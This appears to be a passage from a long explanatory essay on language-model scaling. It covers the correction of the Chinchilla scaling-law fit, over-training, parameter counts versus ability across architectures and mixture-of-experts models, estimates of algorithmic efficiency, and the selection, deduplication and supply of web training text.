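The formula published in 2022 also had a flaw, and it shows up in a simple calculation. With compute fixed, having 1% more parameters means having 1% fewer tokens. The loss from limited parameters then falls by about α% of its value, and the loss from limited data rises by about β% of its value. At the best division of the compute these changes cancel, so

α × loss from limited parameters = β × loss from limited data

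For Chinchilla, the published values give 0.028 on the left side of the equation and 0.046 on the right. By this formula, Chinchilla should have been even smaller and trained on more text, although its designers intended it to be close to the optimum.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated the discrepancy. They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 of them from a chart in the paper. The position of each dot gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss. Their new fit was

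*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01 / *N*^0.3478 + 2085.43 / *D*^0.3658

With these values, both sides of the balance for Chinchilla equal 0.028. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the first two methods, whereas the published formula had implied about 70.

Hoffmann and colleagues had made two mistakes. Their fitting program stopped too early because they had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the remaining improvements look too small to pursue. They had also rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical training set. The published range for the exponent for the growth of parameters, 0.454 to 0.455, was also implausibly narrow. Establishing it would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and the team had run fewer than 500. One of the lead researchers on the original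 paper confirmed the problem with the fitting program.

With the correction, the predicted loss is 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's is still lower, but the gap is about half as large as before. The measured benchmark scores do not depend on the formula.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper differ by up to 15% from those implied by the model dimensions it gives. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts and got a ratio close to 20 tokens per parameter each time. When they deliberately multiplied every count by the same factor, the ratio changed but stayed steady as compute grew. Adding the same number to every count made the ratio drift with compute, because a constant is a larger share of a small model's count. Leaving out the embedding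 tables has a similar effect, which helps to explain why omitting them skewed the 2020 result when errors of up to 15% did not skew the 2022 one.

### What a parameter count can predict

With the corrected formula, we can see how much developers gained by building larger models between 2020 and 2022:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 2.01 |
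| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 2.00 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.97 |

These are predictions for models of the same sizes trained in DeepMind's way, because the real models used different texts and vocabularies. MT-NLG has three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but its predicted loss is only 0.7% lower. Kaplan and colleagues' law for parameters alone, which assumes there is enough text, predicts a loss 8% lower. Even 0.7% may be optimistic, because MT-NLG has close to as few tokens per parameter as five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded from their fit. Those runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were far higher than the formula predicted.

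The parameter count predicted loss well in 2020 because Kaplan and colleagues gave their models enough text and trained them all in nearly the same way. Developers then kept adding parameters while the text stayed at about 300 billion tokens. The count lost most of its predictive value, and the smallest of the four models was the best.

Training compute is a better guide because it includes both parameters and data, but it can also mislead. MT-NLG used about one and a half times as much compute as Chinchilla. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) explains that the law for compute follows from the law for parameters and tokens if developers always split compute between the two in the best way. A model trained with a very different split may do no better than a model trained with a good split on a small fraction of the compute.

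A scaling law also assumes that the network's design, the training method and the kind of text stay the same. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of publicly known methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved results as much as using twelve times the compute would have, and improved methods were equivalent to 3.7 times the compute. They measured performance with fairly easy question-answering tests, and the figures may be quite different for large models. But even a much smaller effect would mean that a curve fitted in 2019 underestimates what the same compute can achieve now.

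### Training past the optimum

Developers accepted that GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on too little text, and then trained later models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Patel and Han write that the leading companies' models are now up to 100 times past the optimum, which would mean about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

Researchers call this *over-training*, although the extra text doesn't make the model worse. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) defines it as training on more tokens per parameter than would give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. The 2022 optimum doesn't include the cost of using the model after training. A model needs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, so a smaller model is cheaper to run.

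Under the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half as many as Chinchilla, would match Chinchilla's predicted loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens. That takes 30% more training compute (an extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP). The smaller model then saves 70 billion operations on each token it processes in use, which offsets the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A widely used model can process far more than that. But a model can only be shrunk so far, because training on more text doesn't reduce the loss that comes from having limited parameters. The formula implies that a model with 10 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla, even with unlimited text.

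Another reason to prefer a small model is that it can make more attempts at a problem with the same compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its calculation. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, a large model with a 20% chance on each attempt would succeed at least once in four attempts 59% of the time. With the same compute, a model half its size could make eight attempts, and it would succeed at least once 73% of the time even if its chance on each attempt were only 15%.

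Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 small models and found that the best choice for a fixed budget per answer was a much smaller model trained on much more text than the 2022 rule recommends. The models they then trained this way did better than models with the recommended ratio. The advantage remained after further training on specific tasks, although the over-trained models were harder to improve that way. None of the models had more than 901 million parameters, and the tests were simple. The method also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. This is reasonable for computer programs, which can be run and tested, but less so for essays, where someone still has to pick the best attempt.

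Over-training also makes scaling laws harder to fit. If every model in a study has 20 tokens per parameter, parameters and data always rise together, and researchers cannot separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested laws fitted to models with one ratio on models with other ratios. The 2022 formula explained on average 78% of the variation in loss among the new models, and the 2020 formula only 50%. A law fitted near the optimum may therefore poorly predict the loss of a model trained on a hundred times as much text per parameter.

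Researchers are still changing the formula. In the 2022 version, adding parameters lowers the loss by the same amount however much text the model reads, whereas in the 2020 version the benefit depends on the amount of text. *Skaling* (2026) combines the separate exponents of 2022 with the interaction between parameters and data from 2020. On one large set of training runs, its formula had about a third of the 2022 formula's error in predicting the loss of larger models, and less than half the error for longer training. For models well outside the fitted range in both size and training length, the new formula was only slightly more accurate than the 2022 one when fitted to the full set of runs, but about six times as accurate when fitted to a much narrower selection.

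The fitting methods are also disputed. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) discusses how quite different laws can describe the same training runs about equally well, and cites recent work on systematic errors in the parabola method of 2022. Even if two laws give the same results for every model a laboratory has trained, their predictions can differ for a model with a hundred times the compute, and training that model is the only sure way to find out which law is right.

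## Networks of equal size and unequal ability

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe networks of one design, trained in much the same way. We can find out how much ability depends on things other than size by comparing networks of equal size that differ in training or design.

Training makes the biggest difference. An untrained model, however many parameters it has, can do little better than give every token equal probability. With the 50,257-token vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used, that means a loss of about 10.8. The loss is higher still if the model's random parameters are large, because the model then gives high probabilities to arbitrary tokens.

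The smallest model in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" had 768 parameters, not counting its embedding tables, and the paper's law for parameters predicts that it would have a loss of about 6.9 after full training. An untrained copy of the paper's largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, would have a much higher loss despite being about two million times the size.

Partly trained networks fall in between. Another formula from the same paper predicts the loss during training. If each step uses a large batch of text, the formula gives a model with a billion parameters a loss of about 3.4 after 2,100 steps, 2.7 after 10,000 and 2.4 after 100,000. A fully trained model with 10 million parameters would also reach 3.4. The parameter count is therefore informative only if we also know how far training has gone.

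### Different designs at 740 million parameters

Before the Transformer, most language models were *recurrent networks*, which read a text one token at a time and keep a summary of it in a fixed-size memory. The LSTM was the most common type. A Transformer can use attention to draw on any earlier token within its window. The LSTMs that Kaplan and colleagues trained for comparison did as well as Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, which had more text before them to use.

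Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They pretrained every model on the same text for the same number of steps, then trained it further on a mixture of language tasks. Five of the designs had versions of almost exactly the same size:

| Design | Parameters | Computation per pass (Transformer = 1) | Pretraining loss | Score on questions about a passage |
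|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 738 million | 1.00 | 1.61 | 88.6 |
| GLU-Transformer | 748 million | 1.02 | 1.56 | 86.2 |
| Funnel Transformer | 739 million | 0.66 | 1.69 | 83.8 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 741 million | 1.20 | 1.76 | 76.3 |
| Performer | 739 million | 0.96 | 2.16 | 30.8 |

The GLU-Transformer changes some of the arithmetic within each layer, and the Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it passes through the layers. Lightweight convolutions combine each token only with its near neighbours, which makes it hard to compare a question with a distant part of the passage. The Performer replaces attention with an approximation that needs less computation. It had the same number of parameters as the Transformer and used almost as much computation overall, so neither its parameter count nor its computation explains its low score.

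A standard Transformer with 16 million parameters scored 73.6 on the same questions, more than twice the large Performer's score. Yet its pretraining loss was higher, at 2.47, so comparing losses across designs can also mislead.

Some designs got worse as they grew. The Performer's score fell from 37.8 to 30.8 when its parameter count more than tripled. ALBERT reuses the same parameters in every layer. When it grew from 15 million to 34 million parameters and used nine times as much computation, its average on GLUE, a collection of language tests, fell from 73.7 to 62.9. Tay and colleagues followed the training settings of an earlier Transformer, which may have put other designs at a disadvantage. Better settings might narrow the gaps, but size alone would predict the scores only if the settings accounted for all of the gaps.

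This is consistent with the earlier finding that a Transformer's proportions hardly matter. Wide and narrow Transformers can both attend to earlier tokens, whereas several of the alternatives restrict or approximate attention.

### Total and active parameters

Even within one model, developers can report two very different parameter counts. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers contain a set of sub-networks, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses which of them to use for each token. Suppose a layer has eight experts and uses two at a time:

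1. The router multiplies the numbers that represent the token by its own parameters, which gives each expert a score.
2. It selects the two experts with the highest scores, say 0.6 and 0.2.
3. Those two experts process the token, and the other six do nothing.
4. The layer adds the two outputs together, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 in proportion to their scores.

The next token may go to different experts. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, so nobody has to decide in advance what each expert should do. All the experts take up memory, but only the selected ones use computation.

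Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, which takes about 208 billion operations. A *dense* model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token, would take 5.6 trillion. K3 selects 16 of its 896 experts (1.8%) for each token, but 3.7% of its parameters are active because some parts of the model process every token. If all the experts are the same size, these always-active parts have about 55 billion parameters and the selected experts have about 49 billion.

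To see which count predicts performance better, we can compare dense Transformers with the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design that Tay and colleagues also trained:

| Model | Total parameters | Computation per pass (smaller dense model = 1) | Pretraining loss | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Transformer | 223 million | 1.0 | 1.75 | 83.8 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.0 billion | 1.1 | 1.66 | 84.2 |
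| Dense Transformer | 2.9 billion | 5.6 | 1.49 | 87.8 |

The Switch Transformer has nine times the parameters of the smaller dense model but uses about the same computation. Its extra experts helped, but much less than the same number of ordinary parameters would have. Interpolating between the dense models suggests that a dense model would need roughly 480 million parameters to match the Switch Transformer's loss. On the GLUE tests, the Switch Transformer was hardly better than the smaller dense model. Its active parameter count therefore underestimates its ability, but is a better guide here than its total count, which greatly overestimates it.

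More recent scaling laws predict larger gains from the extra experts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one in which a mixture-of-experts model matches a dense model trained with seven times the compute, for training runs of 10²² FLOP. Another gives a factor of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The advantage grows with compute in both, but their estimates of its size clearly differ.

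If the sevenfold gain applied to Kimi K3, K3 would match a dense model with about 730 billion parameters trained on the same text. That is seven times K3's active parameter count and about a quarter of its total. This is only a rough illustration, because K3 is larger than the models used to derive these laws and has a different mix of experts. A forecast for such a model needs both parameter counts and the amount of training text.

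### Why loss might follow a power law

A theory of scaling should explain why larger networks do better and why the improvement is so gradual. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) divides the explanations into those that resemble nearest-neighbour methods, those that resemble kernel methods, and combinations of the two.

The physicists Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed a nearest-neighbour explanation. They start from the *dimension* of the data, *d*, the number of independent ways the data can vary. Photographs of one object under different lighting might vary in only two ways, the direction and brightness of the light, even though each photograph has millions of pixels.

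Suppose the network divides the range of possible data into about *N* small regions, where *N* is its number of parameters, and makes a simple straight-line approximation within each. Halving the width of every region takes 2^*d* times as many regions. If the correct answer varies smoothly, halving the width cuts the error to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth. The loss above its unavoidable minimum should then fall as

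loss ∝ *N*^(−4/*d*)

Doubling the number of parameters would cut this loss to a sixteenth with one dimension, halve it with four, and lower it by only 5% with 53. The 5% matches the 2020 law for language only because the 53 was calculated from that law's exponent of 0.076. The corrected 2022 formula, which first subtracts an unavoidable loss, has an exponent of 0.35 for parameters and implies about 12 dimensions. To test the theory, researchers therefore have to measure the dimension separately. Sharma and Kaplan did this with small artificial tasks, and the prediction fitted well, but the dimension of human language is much harder to measure.

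Kernel theories attribute the power law to a long tail of rare patterns in the data, each of which helps a little. For example, the most important pattern might add 1 to the loss until the network learns it, the second 1/4, the third 1/9, and so on. A network that learns the *n* most important patterns then has a loss of about 1/*n*, so ten times the capacity cuts the loss by about nine-tenths. If the patterns lose importance more slowly, the loss also falls more slowly.

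Bahri, Dyer and colleagues combined these ideas in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* and added a case in which the dimension doesn't matter. If a network's size is fixed and it already has plenty of data, more data mainly averages out chance variation. The part of the loss due to limited data then shrinks in proportion to 1/*D*, where *D* is the amount of data, so ten times the data cuts that part to a tenth. The slower, dimension-dependent law applies when the network is large enough to use ever finer detail in the data.

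All these explanations assume that the network has a definite task, that training finds parameter values close to the best available, that new examples resemble the training examples, and that added parameters can improve the same prediction as the existing ones. They also imply that the slope of the scaling curve depends mainly on the data, which is hard to reconcile with evidence that recurrent networks and Transformers improve at different rates on the same text. Possibly the theories apply to designs that can use the relevant information, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, has a fixed memory that discards some of it.

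The internet in Kelly's comparison does not meet more basic assumptions. Its pages and links were not working together on a prediction that another page could improve. A new page about a rare disease might be very useful to readers, but it would not make the rest of the web any better at diagnosis. Even if the number of pages grew a thousandfold, these theories would not predict an improvement.

### Measuring progress in methods

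Language models can improve without more training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores substantially higher on MMLU, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Researchers describe such gains as increases in *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning that a method needs less training compute to reach a given level of performance. If a new method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to match a model that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with an old one, efficiency has risen sixfold. Despite the name, most estimates include gains from better training data.

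Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. They first had to compare models that had taken different tests, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Their formula gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. If its capability is one unit higher and the slope is 1, it scores 73%. A program adjusts all the values until the formula fits the known scores as closely as possible. We can then compare two models even if they have no test in common, as long as other models connect their tests.

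The next step separates the effect of compute from that of better methods, using

*C* = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* the quality of the method. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had trained four models of different sizes with the same method, so differences in capability should be due to compute. The average was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. Among the most capable models at each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, developers would have needed to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

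This result depends heavily on *k*. The Llama 2 models alone give a gain of a factor of 4 a year, while the Llama 3.1 models, whose capability rose less with compute, give a factor of 20. If compute helps less, better methods must account for more of the progress. Including statistical error, the range is a factor of 1 to 50 a year. The lower end would mean no progress in methods, which is hard to believe given examples like gpt-oss-20b, but the calculation does not rule it out. The calculation also applies a relation from 12 Llama models to leading models from other companies, whose training compute often has to be estimated.

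*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates that agree more closely, putting the time for the required compute to halve at six to eight months, or a gain of roughly three to four times a year. However, one is an informal guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another is based on the falling price of running models rather than on training. The third, from a 2024 study that Anson Ho also led, rests on the assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports a criticism that this assumption might have made the estimate up to nine times too high.

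In the same article, from February 2026, Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain each year if later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. He also raises a good objection to this estimate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain every year would make the newer model's methods nearly a million times as efficient, and the two models do not look different enough for that. Better data may explain part of the gap. Another possible explanation is that some methods become more valuable as training runs grow.

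### Gains that grow with the training run

A method has a *scale-dependent* gain if how much compute it saves depends on the size of the training run. Because developers keep increasing compute, a few such methods could produce years of apparent progress without any new inventions.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The Transformer's advantage more than tripled between those two losses, although neither design changed.

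They also built a "retro" Transformer by undoing four improvements made since 2017. Its loss fell at nearly the same rate as the modern version's, so the improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested. Most individual changes to the activation functions, the learning-rate schedule and other components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The changes from the LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a combined gain of 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times obtained by measuring each change separately and multiplying the gains.

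The researchers then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a large training run in 2023:

| Change | Estimated efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times |
| Better division of compute between parameters and data | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6 times |
| Total from 2012 to 2023 | 3,360 times |

Because the gains multiply, each change's share of the total has to be measured in logarithms. By that measure, the first two changes account for 88%. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, so a small laboratory that adopted every new method would have gained far less than a company with a large computing budget.

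These extrapolations go far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that an earlier version of the study extended its results over five orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the result. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an earlier version's total of 6,930 times for the same period, about twice the current figure. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the LSTM's slope is uncertain and that better settings might have improved its performance. They also assumed that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold gain, whereas the newer scaling laws suggest a larger one that grows with compute. A larger gain would make their total too low but strengthen their point about scale.

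Because some gains depend on scale, the yearly figure also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts models that use the same method but are trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the advantage over an LSTM grows with compute. Compared with dense Transformers, their efficiency is twice as high at every level of compute, so it shows no yearly rise.

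The problem is smaller if developers compare each new method with the previous year's. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 method would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen by a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company can also use the 2026 method to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 method would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, efficiency at constant compute has risen by a factor of 2.5.

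Davidson asks whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own progress while compute stays roughly constant. The second calculation is the relevant one for that question, but he thinks companies probably use the first. He concludes that scale-dependent gains inflate their estimates only a little, because compute grows far less in one year than in the decade that separates LSTMs from recent models. This argument is reasonable, but companies have not published the measurements needed to check it.

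Tadepalli studied the same question with a mathematical model and found that the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer, more than all the other inputs together. One of the four estimates of that rate he combined counts only gains that don't depend on scale, and comes to about 9% a year. Another, based on the price of running models, is roughly a threefold gain a year.

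The benefit of reinforcement learning may also depend on a model's size. A reward can only reinforce a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one, so a method that greatly improves a larger model might not help a small one. Forethought considers this likely but finds no conclusive evidence, partly because researchers have no agreed way to measure how well the resulting skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks. If Forethought is right, researchers could test a valuable method on small models, see no benefit, and abandon it.

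## The web as training text

The web contained the huge amount of text that developers of language models needed, but they still had to decide which pages to use. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, had been copying web pages into a free archive since 2007. OpenAI's researchers tried this archive for their model GPT-2 but found too much unintelligible text in it, and checking the pages by hand would have been too expensive. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers let users of the discussion site Reddit select the pages instead.

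To build WebText, the researchers collected the pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 "karma", roughly upvotes minus downvotes. They took this score as a sign that other users had found the page interesting, educational or just funny. The rule produced 45 million links. After removing duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, which many tests draw on, they had slightly more than 8 million documents.

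GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and set new records on seven of eight test datasets without training on any of them. Its training text, WebText, contained examples of tasks that nobody had labelled as such. For instance, one page quoted a politician in French and then translated the quote into English. Radford and colleagues reasoned that a large enough model would learn such tasks because doing so would help it predict the next word.

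### Votes, links and classifiers

For GPT-3, OpenAI went back to Common Crawl and filtered it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the filter as a classifier trained on WebText, Wikipedia and books. Such a classifier learns from examples which features distinguish good pages from ordinary ones, then gives each new page a score. A page that repeats "cheap", "buy" and "click here" might score low, and an explanation of how vaccines work might score high. Developers keep the pages above a chosen score. Reddit users' votes therefore influenced the selection even among pages that nobody had posted on Reddit.

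Counting links works much less well. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) explains that Common Crawl's crawler decides what to fetch partly from a map of the web with 200 billion links. The crawler ranks sites by *harmonic centrality*. Each site that links directly to a given site adds 1 to its score, each site two links away adds 1/2, each one three links away adds 1/3, and so on.

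Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, tested whether this ranking finds good training text. He scored 3 million pages with ten classifiers and simulated crawlers that could fetch only a tenth of them. Starting with the most central sites yielded 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as a random order, depending on the classifier. A crawler given a list of the good sites in advance would have found 4 to 8 times as many. Reading three pages from each site and then fetching the rest of the best sites did almost as well.

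Ostendorff's measure favours this last method, because a classifier both chooses the sites and judges the result. But an earlier experiment he cites, Craw4LLM, trained language models on the pages each crawler found. Fetching the most linked-to pages first gave 69.5% of the performance of the best possible selection, compared with 78.1% for random pages and 95.3% for pages chosen by a classifier. Links show that a page is prominent, but it may be prominent for many reasons. The Reddit rule also required several people to approve of the page itself.

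*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that human judgements of quality were also of limited value for identifying good training text. Its best filter was a simple classifier that used single words and pairs of neighbouring words and was trained on carefully chosen examples.

### From nine billion tokens to 240 trillion

WebText was never released, but an open copy, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens. Later collections are far larger:

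| Collection | Tokens | How its makers chose the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 9 billion | Pages linked from popular Reddit posts |
| C4 | 160 billion | Simple rules applied to one crawl |
| The Pile | 300 billion | 22 sources, including research papers, code and patents |
| RefinedWeb, public part | 600 billion | Rules and removal of duplicates |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | Educational pages from FineWeb |
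| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | Rules, removal of duplicates and a classifier |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | Rules and removal of duplicates |
| DCLM-Pool | 240 trillion | Everything in Common Crawl before 2023 |

FineWeb has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). Developers now usually combine web text with other material. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens of web pages, code, PDF documents and machine-written text. Developers who want to avoid legal risk over copyright have less text to choose from. Common Corpus, which Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) call the largest open collection for pretraining, has about 2 trillion tokens, all out of copyright or under a permissive licence.

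The size of a text collection is a poor predictor of how good a model trained on it will be. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 280 billion tokens each, changing only the filter used to select the text. The models' scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, ranged from 35% to 44%. Their final collection, DCLM-Baseline, keeps less than 2% of the 240 trillion tokens they started with. A model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens from it scored 64%, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

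### The same page in ninety crawls

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at more than 300 billion pages. That figure includes duplicates, because the crawler revisits many pages and many sites copy each other.

While building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues tried removing all the copies from 96 crawls, which held 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. They worked backwards from the newest crawl, deleting any document that closely resembled one they had already kept. This left only 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on a sample of them did little better than one trained with the duplicates left in.

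To find out why, they looked at a crawl from 2013, which had lost about 90% of its text. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that survived and another on 171 billion tokens recovered from the deleted part. The deleted text was better, and the surviving text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. A likely reason is that useful pages stay online for years and so appear in later crawls, while much of what appears only once is junk. Removing copies across all the crawls therefore left a higher proportion of junk.

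Penedo and colleagues then removed duplicates only within each crawl. This left 20 trillion tokens, five times as many as before, and the resulting model was better. Further filters reduced the total to 15 trillion. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a subset less than a tenth that size, did much better still on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Across these steps, a smaller collection was sometimes better and sometimes worse than the larger one it came from.

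### Better data against better methods

Patel and Han's September 2026 experiment measured the gains from six years of this work. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe, which includes the network's design and training settings, and one public text collection. The recipes included GPT-2 for 2019 and OLMo-2 for 2025, and the collections ranged from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of recipes and collections at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best division between parameters and tokens for each combination and budget.

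The collections contain different text, so Patel and Han could not fairly compare losses. Instead, they used ten sets of mostly multiple-choice questions to work out how much compute each combination needed to reach a given score. At the largest budget, this method gave the 12-fold efficiency gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from recipes.

The growth of the collections can explain hardly any of the gain from data. At around 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText is larger than that. The newer collections helped because their pages were more useful on average. The Pile has more than thirty times as many tokens as OpenWebText but gave much worse results. Patel and Han suggest that its patents, legal opinions and scientific papers were little help with everyday questions in English, and expect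 it to overtake OpenWebText in larger training runs.

The gains from the data and the recipe would multiply to a factor of 44 if they were fully independent. Patel and Han consider them mostly independent, because the sum of one effect for the data and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores across 49 combinations. But when they changed both together, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Either the gains overlap or the estimate depends heavily on the score at which the models are compared.

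The paper acknowledges that its tests were easy and that different data might do better on harder tests in programming or mathematics. The results also depend on which recipe and collection represent each year, and on the learning rate, which the researchers could tune only roughly. The experiment did not cover some improvements to models, such as better ways of dividing text into tokens.

Their most important caution is that the benefit of an improvement can depend on the size of the model. Much research on models has made very large training runs possible. As networks grow, the corrections during training can become uncontrollably large or vanish, and memory runs out. A new arrangement of layers that prevents such problems may save almost no compute in a small model, but the large model could not be trained without it. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that some of the biggest gains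 from new designs appear only with more compute. Better data, however, might matter less to a large model, which has room to learn from good pages despite the bad ones.

### When more junk helps

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested that last possibility. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time, repeating the text when necessary. With little compute, the unfiltered text was the worst choice, but for models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually beat all five filtered versions.

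They also added web pages with the words in random order. The smallest model did worse, but a 330-million-parameter model, given enough training, did better with these pages than without them. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn something from it. Adding meaningless strings of letters did little lasting harm to the larger models.

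Filtering is still useful. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the whole 240-trillion-token pool would overtake a filtered version only at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times the largest pretraining run they cite. They extrapolated this figure from samples of up to 10 billion tokens. These samples contain fewer duplicates than the full archive, and the filtered versions were so small that models were trained on them many times over. For training a model today, a good page is still more useful than a bad one, but how much more depends on the size of the model and the supply of good pages.

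### How much usable text is left

The stock of training text depends on the quality of pages as well as their number. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, from June 2024, estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate allows for poor text and for training on the same text more than once.

A 2022 estimate of the stock of high-quality text was about 10 trillion tokens. The estimate has since risen, mainly because of two research findings rather than growth of the web. Researchers learned that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, which made the estimated stock about five times as large. They also learned that models can be trained on the same text several times with little loss of benefit, which increased the estimate by a further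 factor of two to five.

The benefit of training on the same text again typically fades after four passes, according to *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026). Training on five trillion tokens four times may be nearly as useful as training on 20 trillion new ones, but training on them forty times is far less useful than training on 200 trillion new ones.

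Epoch AI expected developers to use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with 80% confidence. The date depends on how many tokens they use per parameter. Training on five times the usual number would exhaust the stock by 2027, and training on a hundred times the usual number would exhaust it by 2025. Published figures do not show that developers have used up the stock, although several leading companies do not publish theirs. DeepSeek's V4-Pro model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about a ninth of the estimated stock. Good text is scarcer, and one pass through all of FineWeb would supply little more than half of DeepSeek's total.

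### Text written by models

Developers can also have a model write new training text. The cautious approach is to have it rewrite existing pages. Yu and Xiong trained models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the ideal amount of text. They used a program to reword each document or turn it into another form, such as a question and answer. They rewarded the program for staying faithful to the original and for covering what the models had not yet learned. Measured in equivalent fresh text, this method was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as rereading alone.

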